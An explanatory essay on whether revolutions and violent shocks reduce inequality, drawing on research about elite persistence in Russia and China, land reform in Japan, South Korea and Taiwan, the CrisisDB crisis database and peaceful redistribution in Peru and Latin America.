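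In both Russia and China, peasants gained land from the old elite and then lost control of it to a new one. Russian peasants seized the landlords' estates in 1917 and 1918. The new Communist government approved the seizures and took over the banks and factories. From 1929, Stalin's government forced the peasants into collective farms and deported about 1.8 million people from supposedly rich peasant families in two years. The Chinese Communists followed the same sequence more quickly, completing their land reform in 1953 and moving most farmers into collectives by the end of 1956.

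### Why does a new elite form?

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that any large organization ends up under the control of a few people, even if its aim is equality. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party. Thousands of members can't debate every decision, so they need full-time leaders. These leaders gain experience that other members lack, and they control the party's money and newspapers. They also come to depend on their positions for a living, so they try to keep them.

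Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", which says that organizations come to be ruled by a small elite, does not always hold. In the 1950s, the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues described an American printers' union in which two rival parties regularly voted each other out of office. But Michels's argument is most convincing when a movement bans rival parties, as communist revolutionaries did, and needs discipline and secrecy from the start to win a civil war.

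Michels explains why leaders stay in power better than he explains why they live so well. Milovan Djilas, a former vice president of communist Yugoslavia, addressed their privileges in *The New Class* (1957). He argued that communist officials had become a ruling class although none of them personally owned a factory. As a group, they had the rights of an owner, since they could use property, benefit from it and decide what happened to it. Unlike a landlord, an official who lost his post lost nearly everything, and he couldn't leave the post to his children. Leon Trotsky had predicted in 1936 that these limits would eventually make Soviet officials want to turn their privileges into property.

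The end of markets gave officials much of their power. Suppose a town has 20 new apartments and 100 families who want one. In a market, the rent rises until only 20 families are willing and able to pay it. If the state keeps the rent low, an official has to choose the 20 families, and knowing that official becomes useful. The same applies to jobs, university places and, in a famine, food. During the Chinese famine of 1959–61, people from former landlord and rich peasant families were more likely to go hungry than their neighbors, although their parents had had plenty to eat ten years earlier.

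The new elite often came from groups that the old one had excluded. In *The Pull of the Center* (2025), Sen studies family histories from Laos, where communist fighters drew people from poor and remote communities into the party in the 1960s and 1970s. Some of these recruits rose to powerful positions, which changed who belonged to the elite, but their descendants were also more likely to work for the party-state. In Sen's account, this new hereditary advantage came from the skills and connections that families gained by joining the movement and could then pass on.

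Such an elite is hard to remove once in power. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020), an analysis of all authoritarian regimes from 1900 to 2015, finds that those founded in violent social revolution lasted unusually long. Peaceful democratic revolutions are easier to reverse. Stanford REAP's *The Fragility of Democratic Revolutions* describes a study by Clarke of 114 revolutions since 1900, which found that opponents later overthrew nearly one in three of the democratic ones, a much higher rate than for leftist revolutions. The armed party that keeps the old elite from returning may also keep its own leaders in power.

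### How unequal was Russia before, during and after Soviet rule?

The Soviet government greatly reduced income inequality, but most of the reduction disappeared within a few years of its fall. *From Soviets to oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2018) combines tax records, household surveys and national accounts. By its estimates, the richest 10 percent of Russians received 45 to 50 percent of all income in 1905, 20 to 25 percent for most of the Soviet period, and more than 45 percent again in the 1990s. The richest 1 percent now receive 20 to 25 percent, at least as large a share as in the United States.

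The Soviet figures make society look more equal than it was. Senior officials had better apartments, country houses and access to special shops, none of which appears in their salaries. Novokmet and colleagues call monetary inequality under communism artificially low "to some extent." But a country house that came with a job was not private wealth, since the official could not sell it or use it to build a business empire.

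After 1991, the Russian government sold or gave away state companies, and well-connected buyers got some of the largest oil and metal producers very cheaply. The sociologist Olga Kryshtanovskaya and the political scientist Stephen White found in 1996 that about three-fifths of Russia's new business elite came from the *nomenklatura*, the holders of posts that the Communist Party controlled. Trotsky's prediction had largely come true, though much later than he expected. By 2015, rich Russians held about as much financial wealth abroad as the whole population held at home.

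Average income per adult in Russia was about 40 percent higher in 2016 than in 1989, but Meduza's *The top 1% controls a third of the wealth* (2019), a news report on this research, notes that the poor were earning less than in Soviet times. Inequality rose much less in China and in the formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe, so how a country leaves communism apparently has a large effect on inequality.

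Inequality in Russia has returned to its old level, but few of the oligarchs descend from tsarist nobles.

### Did China's old elite recover?

In China, the grandchildren of the old rural elite are better off than their neighbors, even though the Communists took their families' land and kept many of their parents out of school. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) presents unusually good evidence for this, because the Communists recorded who had belonged to the elite. During the land reform, local committees labeled each rural household as landlord, rich peasant, middle peasant, poor peasant or hired laborer. Children inherited their father's label, and the authorities used it for decades in deciding who could study or get a good job.

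The economists used two kinds of sources that contain these labels. County gazetteers, which are local chronicles, list how much land each class owned before and after the reform. Alesina and colleagues found usable pre-reform figures for 639 of about 1,400 rural counties. For the families, they used a 2010 national survey that recorded people's class label, income, schooling and attitudes. Their rural sample has 26,400 adults, about 5 percent of them from landlord or rich peasant families.

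Before China's land reform, landlords owned about six times as much land as poor peasants. Afterwards, they owned slightly less than poor peasants in two-thirds of the counties, and the average Gini coefficient for land within a county had fallen from 0.5 to under 0.1. The Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 then removed the old elite's advantage in education. Almost all senior high schools and colleges closed for a time, and those that reopened chose students largely by class label. In 2010, members of the old elite families born between 1940 and 1965 earned about 18 percent less than other people of the same age in the same county.

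The gap reversed in their children's generation, born between 1966 and 1990. People whose grandparents had belonged to the old elite earned 16 percent more than their peers and had 11 percent more years of schooling. (The 16 percent figure is from the March 2021 revision. The first draft, *Persistence through Revolutions*, from April 2020, gave 17 percent.) Their income advantage was about 71 percent as large as that of families with a Communist Party member. The two groups are almost entirely separate, so China now has two rural elites, one from before the revolution and one from after it.

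Alesina and colleagues also calculate how likely a person is to be in the top tenth by income if their grandparents were:

| Country | Chance of being in the top tenth |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 10.1% |
| Canada | 11.1% |
| Russia | 13.0% |
| United States | 14.1% |
| China | 14.5% |

If grandparents made no difference, the chance would be 10 percent everywhere. The advantage in China is therefore real but limited, since more than 85 percent of these grandchildren are outside the top tenth.

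The ranking is also less secure than the figures suggest. Few countries have income data for three generations, so the economists estimated the other countries' figures from two, assuming that each generation passes on its position in the same way. Suppose children of the top tenth have a 30 percent chance of staying there, and everyone else has a 7.8 percent chance of getting in. The grandchildren's chance is then

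0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.078 = 0.145, or 14.5 percent

But research on Danish wealth, which Alesina and colleagues cite, suggests that families can keep more of their advantage over three generations than such a calculation implies. If the same is true of incomes elsewhere, the other countries' figures are too low, and China may not be less mobile than they are. Taiwan also had a reset, a large land reform in the same years. The safest reading is that two revolutions did not make China clearly more mobile than countries that had neither.

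### How did the families recover?

Alesina and colleagues reject the most obvious explanation for the income gap, that the old elite hid some of its wealth, because these families went hungry more often than others during the famine and because collectivization soon ended private ownership of land. Rural families did not get their property back after the 1970s. There is also little sign that help from rich relatives explains the gap, since members of the old elite were slightly less likely than others to receive money from relatives outside the household. Migration and private-sector jobs don't explain it either.

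The economists doubt that the pattern they found arose because the killing left only the most capable families alive. They think that most of the old elite survived and that there was too little killing to have this effect. In the counties with data, violence during the land reform was not linked to how unequally land had been distributed. But only 67 counties have such data, so selective killing is harder to rule out than hidden wealth.

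Alesina and colleagues find support for two other channels, one of which is what parents taught their children at home. The generation that lost its schooling still outscored its peers on a reading test by about as much as two extra years of school would predict. Its children were more likely to say that hard work determines success, and they worked about 235 more hours a year. The differences in attitude were largest among people who lived with their parents and almost absent among those whose parents had died early, which suggests that families passed these attitudes on directly.

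Controlling for these values and attitudes reduces the income gap by 75 percent, but they may not cause that much of it, because success may also lead people to believe in hard work. The economists reply that teenagers from these families hold such views before they earn anything, and that people's answers barely changed when their incomes did.

The other channel is kinship. The Communists could confiscate land and close schools, but they would have had to break up families to stop this kind of inheritance. Descendants of the old elite tend to marry one another and to stay in closer contact with relatives. Their income advantage is larger in counties where a few surnames are unusually common, a sign of strong clans, while the advantage of Communist Party families is smaller there. Former slaveholders' families in the American South seem to have recovered through similar connections. The Tang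 aristocracy lost its network and did not recover, but *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) finds that elite families survived the fall of the Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century.

### Did nothing really change?

The Chinese study suggests that a revolution can shrink an elite's advantage even if the same families end up on top. Before the revolution, landlords had six times as much land as poor peasants. Today the landlords' grandchildren earn 16 percent more than other people. Land and income are different measures, so the two figures can't show exactly how much the advantage shrank, but earning somewhat more than one's neighbors is a much smaller advantage than owning the fields they work in.

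A family can regain its rank after a revolution even though inequality has fallen. Suppose one family in a village has 60 acres and nine others have 10 each. Revolutionaries divide the land equally, so each family has 15. Two generations later, the formerly rich family has 18 acres and the others have a little under 15 each. It is the richest family again, but the Gini coefficient, which was 0.3 before the revolution, is now about 0.02.

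Piketty, Zucman and the economist Li Yang estimate that the share of income going to the richest 10 percent of Chinese rose from 27 percent in 1978 to 41 percent in 2015. But this inequality is mostly new, and is based on business, housing and the gap between city and countryside. Within provinces, the counties where land had been most unequally distributed before 1949 had relatively equal housing by 2000.

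China's property system has also stayed different. Rural land still belongs to collectives and urban land to the state, so nobody can rebuild a landed estate by buying out poor farmers. But this also means farmers can't sell their land in bad times or when they move to a city. In Mexico, a 1992 reform ended land distribution and allowed *ejido* plots to become private property, but *ejidos* and other village communities still hold about half of the country's land.

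The French Revolution permanently changed property rules but did not make wealth much more equal. Peasants stopped owing feudal dues, and the Church never got its estates back. French armies also carried parts of the new legal order abroad. But the new laws protected large private fortunes as firmly as small ones. According to Piketty, the richest 10 percent of the French owned 80 to 85 percent of all wealth in the early nineteenth century and almost 90 percent by 1910.

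Russia undid more of its revolution than the others did. Private ownership returned, and income is again about as concentrated as it was under the tsars. Even so, several generations lived with much smaller differences in income, under a dictatorship that killed millions. The old nobility's estates are gone, and the largest fortunes now come from oil, gas and metals.

Nobody knows how these countries would have developed without their revolutions. Alesina and colleagues cite genealogical evidence that social mobility in China was quite low between 1300 and 1900. If mobility would have stayed that low without the revolutions, they may have opened up Chinese society considerably, even though it is no more mobile today than the United States.

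## Why did land reform last in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan?

Between 1947 and the mid-1950s, the governments of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan made landlords sell most of the farmland they rented out, then resold it cheaply to tenants. The landlords never got the land back. Most had also lost their money to inflation, war or poor compensation, and new laws made it hard to rebuild an estate. Unlike Chinese peasants, the new owners kept their farms as private property, which gave millions of families a reason to defend the new arrangement.

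### How did the reforms work?

Before the reforms, tenants in all three places typically paid at least half their harvest in rent. *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025) describes the Japanese and Taiwanese reforms, and *Land Reform in Korea, 1950* (Shin) describes the South Korean one.

| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main transfers | 1947–49 | 1948 and 1950 | 1951–58 |
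| What landlords could keep | 1 hectare of rented-out land, or none if they lived elsewhere | About 3 hectares, if they farmed it themselves | About 3 hectares of average rice land |
| Price of rice land | 40 times the annual rent in 1945 | 1.5 years' harvest | 2.5 years' harvest |
| Payment to landlords | Cash or 30-year bonds | Five-year bonds valued in crops | Bonds valued in crops, and shares in state companies |
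| Farmland worked by its owners | 51%, then 89% | About 39% in the late 1930s, then nearly all | 59%, then 90% |

Japan carried out its reform under American occupation. Each village elected a land commission of five tenants, three landlords and two owner-farmers. The land price was fixed in yen, so inflation destroyed most of its value. According to Kitamura (2022), in *Tillers of Prosperity*, a tenth of a hectare of rice land cost about 760 yen. That much land produced about 300 kilograms of rice a year. At the official rice prices in Ouchi's *The Japanese Land Reform*, this harvest was worth 300 yen in 1945 and about 12,400 yen in 1950. The price of the land therefore fell from two and a half harvests in 1945 to 6 percent of one harvest in 1950.

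In Japan, most tenants finished paying for their land within a year or two. A landlord who sold three hectares received less than 30,000 yen, under a third of what an industrial worker earned in 1950. Landlords sued, but the Supreme Court ruled against them. A 1952 law then strictly controlled sales of farmland. By 1965, fewer than 2 percent of farmers were pure tenants.

Korea was a Japanese colony until 1945. In 1948 the American military government in the South sold most of the farmland that Japanese owners had left behind to more than 550,000 tenant households. South Korea's National Assembly passed a reform law in April 1949 but argued with the government about the price until early 1950. Officials started to carry out the law about two months before the Korean War began in June 1950.

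The Korean War ruined most of South Korea's landlords. By 1954 the government had paid only 28 percent of the compensation it owed them. Most had lived on their rents and had no other income, so they sold their compensation bonds to dealers for 30 to 60 percent of their value. A few large landlords became industrialists, and some families kept their position because they had paid for their children's higher education.

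The war also hurt the new owners. Kitamura notes in *Land Ownership and Development* (2018) that South Korean farmers owed a quantity of crops instead of a fixed sum of money, so inflation did not reduce their debt as it did in Japan. In Shin's example, a farmer with one hectare paid 30 percent of an average harvest for the land, 23 percent in land tax and about 10 percent in other wartime charges. The total, about 63 percent, was more than the old rent, though the payments for the land would eventually end.

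Many South Korean landlords sold land before the 1950 reform law took effect. Between the end of 1945 and June 1949, the area under tenancy fell from about 1.47 million to 0.83 million hectares. Shin attributes much of this to private sales, often at higher prices than the law later allowed. The 1948 sale and the 1950 law together transferred about 0.58 million hectares, so landlords who sold because they expected reform may have transferred as much land as the reform did.

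Taiwan's reform had three phases, which Kim and Wang (2024) describe in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*. The Kuomintang (KMT), the Nationalist party that lost the Chinese civil war and fled to the island in 1949, first capped rents at 37.5 percent of the annual yield. Rents in a 1948 survey had averaged almost 57 percent. The KMT also required written leases of at least six years.

From 1951 Taiwan's government sold public land, most of it confiscated from Japanese colonists and sugar companies. About 140,000 households bought an average of half a hectare each and paid in crops over ten years.

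Taiwan's 1953 "land to the tiller" law forced private owners to sell any land above the limit. It transferred about 139,000 hectares to almost 195,000 households, at roughly a third of the market price by Chiang and colleagues' estimate. Buyers could not resell for ten years unless they paid early. Chiang and colleagues write that the government overvalued the bonds and shares it gave landlords, who also struggled to sell them because Taiwan had no public market for either. Kim and Wang call the bonds and shares undervalued, perhaps because landlords sold them so cheaply, and note that local elites soon acquired the shares.

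More than two-thirds of the land transferred under Taiwan's 1953 law came from about 87,000 joint owners, many of them relatives who shared a family holding, so not everyone who lost land was a large landlord.

### Why couldn't the landlords stop it?

Fear of communism gave all three governments a strong reason to act. Communists had won support in rural China by promising land to the poor, and North Korea began its own land reform in 1946. Wolf Ladejinsky, an American economist who advised the Japanese and Taiwanese governments, wanted tenants to get land without a revolution. The KMT's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, told senior party members in 1951 to study the Communists' methods and give them "a taste of their own medicine."

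Each government also had its own reasons. Before the war, poor farmers in Japan had supported the military because it promised them new land, according to *Land Reform in Japan* (Williamson, 1951). In Taiwan, KMT troops had killed perhaps 10,000 people while crushing an uprising in 1947, and the party badly needed local supporters. It may also have wanted more control over the rice supply to feed its army.

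But a communist threat was not enough to make land reform succeed. The Philippines had fought a communist-led peasant rebellion in the late 1940s and early 1950s, yet its 1963 land reform achieved little because landowning families had enough influence over politicians to weaken both the law and its enforcement. Chiang and colleagues also count South Vietnam's 1970 reform as only partly carried out, although its government was at war with communists at the time. Landlords there also had close ties to the political elite.

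In Japan and Taiwan, the people in charge did not depend on landlords. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation of Japan, had no obligations to them. The KMT's leaders had come from the mainland and had few connections to Taiwanese landowners. Some of the land in Taiwan and South Korea had belonged to Japanese owners who had gone home and could not resist reform.

South Korea fits this explanation less well. Landlords had allies in its legislature, which shelved a reform bill in 1947. The Americans responded by selling the former Japanese land on their own authority. After independence in 1948, landlords' allies could delay reform but no longer prevent it. In January 1950 a National Assembly committee tried to raise the price of land from 1.5 to 2.4 years' harvest, but the full assembly refused. Tenants could now vote and greatly outnumbered landlords. Landlords also knew that a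 communist government would pay them nothing, so the threat from outside may have weakened their resistance as well as making the government more willing to act.

Local landlords kept more influence over how the South Korean law worked in practice. The committees that decided which land to buy usually consisted of powerful local men. The law exempted school land and small plots set aside for the care of ancestral tombs, so some owners gave their land to a school foundation or claimed it surrounded a grave.

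### Did farms become more productive?

Recent research gives much less support to the view that land reform started rapid growth in Taiwan than in South Korea, and economists disagree about Japan. For decades, many economists held this view of East Asia as a whole. *It's A Good Life On Taiwan Farms After Land Reform* (1965), an article in the government magazine Taiwan Review, likewise said that new owners worked harder and output almost doubled.

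The usual argument is that ownership gives farmers a stronger incentive to work. Suppose an extra week of weeding would add 10 sacks of rice to the harvest, and a farmer considers the effort worthwhile for anything over 7. An owner would do the weeding because he keeps all 10 sacks, but a sharecropper who gives half the harvest to his landlord would not, because he keeps only 5. Making the sharecropper an owner therefore raises output. But a tenant who pays a fixed rent of, say, 50 sacks already keeps every extra sack, so ownership doesn't change this incentive.

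Kim and Wang, who studied about 250 Taiwanese townships, report that tenants normally paid fixed rents. To measure the effect of the public-land sales, they compared townships by how much of the land Japanese owners had held in 1941. For the land-to-the-tiller law, they compared townships with more land in holdings just above the three-hectare limit to those with more just below it. The two groups had been developing similarly, but the reform took more land in the first group.

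Kim and Wang found that Taiwan's public-land sales raised rice yields by about 6 percent in the average township, at most a sixth of the growth in yields between 1950 and 1961. Yields probably rose because the buyers could choose their crops. Farmers on sugar company land had been required to grow cane, and after they bought it many planted a second crop of rice instead. The land-to-the-tiller law had no detectable effect on yields. Kim and Wang think more of the growth came from better rice varieties and fertilizer, which farmers used almost twice as heavily by 1961.

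Kim and Wang suggest that the 1953 law failed to raise yields partly because it made farms too small. They estimate that it reduced the median farm in the average township from about 0.5 to 0.2 hectares, too little to grow enough rice for one adult. This fall is surprisingly large for a law that gave tenants land they already farmed, although the division of jointly owned land may explain some of it. Comparisons between townships also can't detect benefits that reached the whole island, such as political stability.

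In South Korea, sharecropping was common, and the evidence is more favorable. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation*, compared 125 counties. Rice yields grew about 5 percentage points more between 1933 and 1960 in counties where the share of land under tenancy had been 10 percentage points higher before the reform. Those years also included two wars and the division of the country, which may have affected counties differently.

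Kim and Lee also built a model of the farm economy. In the model, the reform raises productivity by 9 percent if tenants kept half their output before the reform. If they kept 80 percent, it lowers productivity, because the loss from limiting farm size exceeds the gain from better incentives. This could help explain why South Korea gained more than Taiwan, where fixed rents already let tenants keep any increase in output.

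Primary school enrollment in South Korea also rose, from 22 percent in 1938 to 61 percent in 1955, but it is uncertain how much of the increase was due to land reform. Enrollment rose at most about one percentage point more in a county with 10 percentage points more tenancy, and this result is statistically weak. The link between tenancy and secondary schooling is somewhat clearer.

The dispute over Japan is mainly about credit. In *The Fable of Land Reform*, Ramseyer (2015) argues that leases had been a way for villagers with money to finance farmers they knew. An investor would buy a field and rent it to a farmer instead of lending him the money to buy it. If the farmer didn't pay, evicting him was much simpler than going through the legal procedure for recovering a loan. The reform ended this arrangement, and Ramseyer finds that productivity grew least in the prefectures where the reform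 had transferred the most land.

Kitamura finds that land reform brought benefits about a decade later, when cheap machines arrived. In 1959 Honda began selling a small motorized tiller for 100,000 yen, when others cost 150,000 or more. In municipalities where owners farmed more of the land, farmers bought more tillers, more young people moved to the cities and farm incomes were higher. The effects were larger where more farmers belonged to agricultural cooperatives, the main source of farm loans. Owners may have been able to borrow against their land, which would have replaced some of the credit that landlords once provided.

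Ramseyer and Kitamura could both be right if farmers lacked credit at first and found new lenders later. Kitamura's evidence is more detailed because it covers thousands of municipalities, while Ramseyer's covers only a few dozen prefectures. However, Kitamura's evidence is mostly about machinery, migration and income, so it does not directly refute Ramseyer's finding on productivity.

Studies of whole economies also conflict on whether land reform moved workers out of farming. İşcan (2018), in *Redistributive Land Reform and Structural Change in Japan, South Korea, and Taiwan*, credits the reforms with at least half of that movement in all three. Kim and Wang find that Taiwan's public-land sales kept people in farming, while the 1953 law pushed women into factories. Across many countries, Mitra, Shifa and colleagues (2026), in *Redistributive Land Reforms, Agricultural Productivity, and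 Structural Change*, find that redistribution lowered output per hectare and kept more workers in agriculture. The damage was worse where governments redistributed land repeatedly, perhaps because owners feared losing it again. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each completed their reforms within about a decade and then protected the new owners.

Land reform could raise tenants' incomes and reduce inequality even if harvests did not grow. A Japanese tenant who grew 100 sacks of rice and paid 50 in rent could keep nearly all 100, before taxes, once he had paid off the land. His income from the field almost doubled at the landlord's expense.

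### Did the new owners vote for stability?

Chiang and colleagues find that land reform moved voters toward conservative parties in Japan and toward the KMT in Taiwan. For Japan, they compared the 1955 election results of 6,408 villages, towns and cities, allowing for each place's vote in 1947, before the land transfers. Where the share of households that received land was about 25 percentage points higher, the two main conservative parties won about 1.5 points more of the vote and the Socialists about 1.5 points less. On average, 49 percent of households received land, so if the effect is proportional, the reform accounts for about 3 of the 13 points the conservatives gained between 1947 and 1955. A second method, based on how much of each place was flat, gives much larger effects, but people on the plains may have voted differently for other reasons.

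The change apparently reached the next generation. In a 1955 survey, tenants' sons were 6 to 11 percentage points more likely to prefer a conservative party than other men of similar age, depending on the comparison group.

The evidence from Taiwan is weaker because the earliest usable elections came almost twenty years after the reform, and opposition parties were illegal. In four elections between 1972 and 1980, the KMT did better in townships where more households had received land and worse where more had lost it. Using average figures, recipients increased its vote by about 9 points and families that lost land reduced it by about 7. The difference is too small to show that the KMT gained votes overall.

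Gratitude doesn't fit as an explanation in Japan, where recipients moved away from the Socialists even though the party had supported the reform and a Socialist prime minister was in office during part of it. Owning land also didn't seem to make people more enthusiastic about business. In later Taiwanese surveys, people in townships with more recipients were no more likely to agree that everyone benefits when the rich earn more, but they were more likely to agree that opposition parties make politics chaotic.

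Chiang and colleagues conclude that new owners wanted stability because they had something to lose. This would explain why recipients supported whichever party was in power or seemed least likely to interfere with property. But the survey evidence comes only from Taiwan, where gratitude to the KMT could also have played a part. Rural support could last even without land transfers. *In Strongman We Trust*, by Hong, Park and Yang, found that cash from a 1970s village program in South Korea won votes for the dictator Park Chung-hee's party, and that the effect persisted when his daughter ran for president in 2012.

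### Did the reforms secure another order?

The reforms broke the power of rural landlords but helped entrench ruling parties in national politics. The KMT kept Taiwan under martial law until 1987 and held the presidency until 2000. Kim and Wang suggest that the party might not have survived there without the rural support it gained from land reform, though nobody can test this. It also relied on imprisonment and executions. In Japan, two conservative parties merged in 1955 to form the Liberal Democratic Party, which dominated politics for decades. It was much less entrenched than the KMT because voters could remove it, and eventually did.

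Some former landlords had a role in local institutions after the reforms. In Taiwan, the KMT reorganized the farmers' associations, which supplied credit and fertilizer, to bring in the new landowners. Luo (2025), in *Redistributing Power*, finds that the old landlord class still influenced who could be a member. The regime tolerated this partly to avoid a rebellion. In Japan, according to Ouchi, some landlords used their education to get jobs in village offices and cooperatives, but these jobs could not give them back the land that had made them powerful.

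The rules meant to stop landlords from returning also made it hard for successful farmers to expand. By the mid-1960s, Ouchi saw Japan's small, scattered farms as an obstacle to further growth. K-Developedia, an online resource on South Korea's development, likewise attributes slow productivity growth in later decades to limits on landholding.

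## How often do shocks overturn entrenched orders, and is violence necessary?

In about two-thirds of the crises in the largest database of past crises, many members of the elite lost their rank, and fewer than half of the crises led to reforms. There is no comparable figure for how often crises reduced inequality. Large falls in inequality have rarely happened without violence, but most violence hasn't produced them. Governments have sometimes changed property rules peacefully.

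### What share of crises brought down an elite?

The most ambitious attempt to count such crises is the Crisis Database (CrisisDB), which covers 168 of them, from prehistory to the industrial age. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) say they built it because earlier research relied on a few famous cases, such as the fall of Rome.

*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024), a summary of an earlier draft, describes how the researchers chose crises to study. They asked historians and searched the literature for periods when unrest or institutional failure seemed to be rising compared with the previous fifty years or so, whether or not a disaster followed. They found 250 candidates and kept the 168 with enough data, including the French Revolution and Japan's Meiji Restoration of 1868. The median crisis lasted 22 years.

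Peter Turchin, who helped create the database, gives further figures in his book *End Times* (2023), which Lerro (2025), in *Ages in Turmoil*, summarizes.

| Outcome | Share of crises | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Many of the elite became commoners | Nearly two-thirds | Lerro |
| Someone tried to exterminate the elite | One-sixth | Lerro |
| Revolution, civil war or both | 75% | Lerro |
| The state was conquered or broke up | 60% | Lerro |
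| Civil war | About 50% | FJehn |
| Societal collapse | About 5% | FJehn |
| Reforms, where there was a revolution | 65% | FJehn |
| Reforms, where there was no revolution | 23% | FJehn |

The two sets of figures may come from different samples, since the database's online records label some crises as part of a "first 100." Their definitions also differ. A state ends if a neighbor annexes it, even if its people go on farming, trading and worshipping as before, so the end of a state is much more common than collapse.

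Reform here means a change that improved people's well-being or freedom, such as wider voting rights or new public services. If a third of the crises involved a revolution, the share of all crises that led to reform would be

⅓ × 65% + ⅔ × 23% = 37%

The true share of revolutions may differ, but a result below half fits FJehn's statement that most crises led to no reforms. The database counts any attempt to overthrow a government through mass mobilization as a revolution, even if the attempt fails.

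Hoyer and colleagues scored the severity of each crisis by counting how many of 15 bad outcomes occurred, and found that severity was unrelated to how much reform followed. The outcomes were also uncorrelated with one another, so knowing that a country had a civil war is little help in guessing what happened to its elite.

Two-thirds is probably too high an estimate of how often crises replaced a ruling elite, because many nobles can lose their rank while others stay in charge. Historical records are also less likely to include crises in which little happened, as FJehn notes, so the database probably has too few of them.

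Missing information adds more uncertainty. Seshat's online *Crisis Consequences* records list a population decline for the collapse of the Classic Maya cities in the ninth century, but apparently mark the fate of the elite as unknown. Suppose that, of 168 crises, 60 ruined the elite, 30 did not, and 78 are unknown. The share that ruined the elite is 67 percent if the unknown cases are left out, but the true figure could be anywhere from 36 to 82 percent. Leaving them out is risky because they are unlikely to be typical. Many come from societies that left few or no written records.

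The records cover six kinds of reform, including changes to constitutions, voting rights and forced labor. They don't include land redistribution or inequality, so they can't be used to calculate how often a crisis led to leveling.

### Why is a list of levelings not enough?

Scheidel's book is mostly a collection of levelings and the shocks that came before them. In his review, Hoyer says Scheidel should also have checked systematically whether such shocks consistently reduced inequality, and whether societies without leveling had avoided such shocks. A historian who starts from levelings will find few of the shocks that left inequality unchanged.

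The following table shows why this matters. It divides an imaginary history into 500 periods, each a generation long:

| | Large leveling | No large leveling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent shock | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| No violent shock | 2 | 398 | 400 |

In this example, 18 of the 20 levelings followed a violent shock, but only 18 of the 100 shocks led to leveling. Violence still matters, because leveling is 36 times as likely after a shock as without one (18 percent compared with 0.5 percent).

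That last result depends on the number of peaceful periods without leveling, which a list of levelings leaves out. If there had been only 9 such periods instead of 398, leveling would have happened in 2 of 11 peaceful periods, or 18 percent, the same rate as after a shock. Violence would have made no difference to the rate, although 90 percent of levelings would still have followed it. This is a concern for societies that were at war much of the time, because they had few peaceful periods.

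It is easy to find real shocks that did not reduce inequality, including the Italian plague of 1629–30, most of the wars that German towns paid for, and the Black Death in Egypt. According to FJehn, the crisis in Egypt led mainly to more repression and did not redistribute wealth. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) add in *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* that Egypt's Mamluk rulers spent money and labor on monuments to themselves instead of on relief, and that a major civil war broke out.

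If Scheidel's thesis is right, the 2 in the table should be a zero. Testing it requires a search for peaceful levelings.

### Can governments redistribute land without a war?

Land redistribution has depended more on who controls the state than on war. In *Autocracy and Redistribution*, Albertus finds that it has happened more often under dictatorships than under democracies, contrary to the old idea that poor voters will use their majority to take from the rich.

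Albertus (2015), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, argues that land reform is likely when rulers have few ties to big landowners and few institutions can stop them. A ruler without such ties gains from breaking up the estates because doing so weakens a rival group and reassures his supporters that he is on their side, even if they get none of the land.

Institutions matter because a reform can fail in many places. A president may oppose it, a legislature may refuse to fund it, officials may side with the landowners, or a court may strike it down. If each had a 70 percent chance of letting a reform through, independently of the others, the reform would survive all four only 24 percent of the time. Under a dictator who controls all four, it depends on a single decision. According to Albertus (2011), in *Political regimes and redistribution*, democracies can also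 redistribute, especially if the old elite was weak when democracy began, as it may be after a revolution. More often, he finds, elites capture the new democracy.

Peru redistributed land without a war. The army took power in 1968 in a nearly bloodless coup, and over the next decade it expropriated most of the country's large estates. The landowning families lost their main source of power, but the reform did less for equality because much of the land went to cooperatives of the estates' permanent workers, who were not the poorest people in the countryside.

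Scheidel could fairly reply that a military government rules by force, and that peasant unrest and a small guerrilla war in the 1960s had frightened Peru's officers into acting. But the threat of violence is much more common than violence on the scale of his four horsemen, and if a threat is enough, a society can change who owns its land without a catastrophe.

### Can reform replace a crisis?

A few societies seem to have come close to a breakdown and avoided it through reform. Hoyer, Turchin and other researchers looked for periods when living standards were falling, the elite was growing and competing for a limited number of positions, or the state was short of money, but no major civil war followed. Resilience's *Reform or ruin* (2025) describes the four cases they studied:

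- In the early Roman Republic (494–287 BCE), common people repeatedly refused to cooperate with the aristocrats, who needed them as soldiers, and won political rights.
- In England (1819–1867), strikes and protests led to labor laws and a wider right to vote.
- In Russia (1855–1881), Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs and reformed the courts and schools.
- In the United States (1914–1939), governments and some leading industrialists accepted unions, safety rules and, later, the New Deal.

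Resilience warns that four cases can be cherry-picked. The cases also had unusual advantages. Rome and England could pay for concessions with wealth from conquered territory, and many of England's poor emigrated.

The four cases are better evidence that reform can be peaceful than that peaceful reform reduces inequality. Despite England's reforms, the richest tenth of the British owned more than 90 percent of private wealth on the eve of the First World War. Many freed Russian serfs ended up paying the state about as much as they had paid their lords, and a revolution came in 1917. Inequality did fall in the United States, but the period includes the First World War and the Great Depression, so it is hard to say how much the reforms contributed.

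Russia ended serfdom without a civil war, an important change in property rules because nobles could no longer own people. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, also without a civil war, although it compensated the slaveholders and not the enslaved. Ending slavery in the American South took a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

### Has inequality fallen in peacetime?

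Latin America is the best-known recent example. Between about 2002 and the mid-2010s, income inequality fell in most of the region's countries, and the average Gini coefficient dropped from about 0.53 to a little below 0.5. More people had finished school, which narrowed the wage gap between educated and uneducated workers. Several governments raised minimum wages and paid cash to poor families, as Brazil did through Bolsa Família. High prices for exports such as soybeans, copper and oil made these policies easier to afford.

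Scheidel is right that this decline was modest. The Gini fell by less than a tenth, whereas in the French case the income share of the top 1 percent fell by more than half. Household surveys also miss much of the income of the very rich, and Brazilian tax records suggest that the top 1 percent lost little or nothing. Scheidel also doubted that the decline would last. It mostly stalled after the mid-2010s, but inequality did not return to its earlier level.

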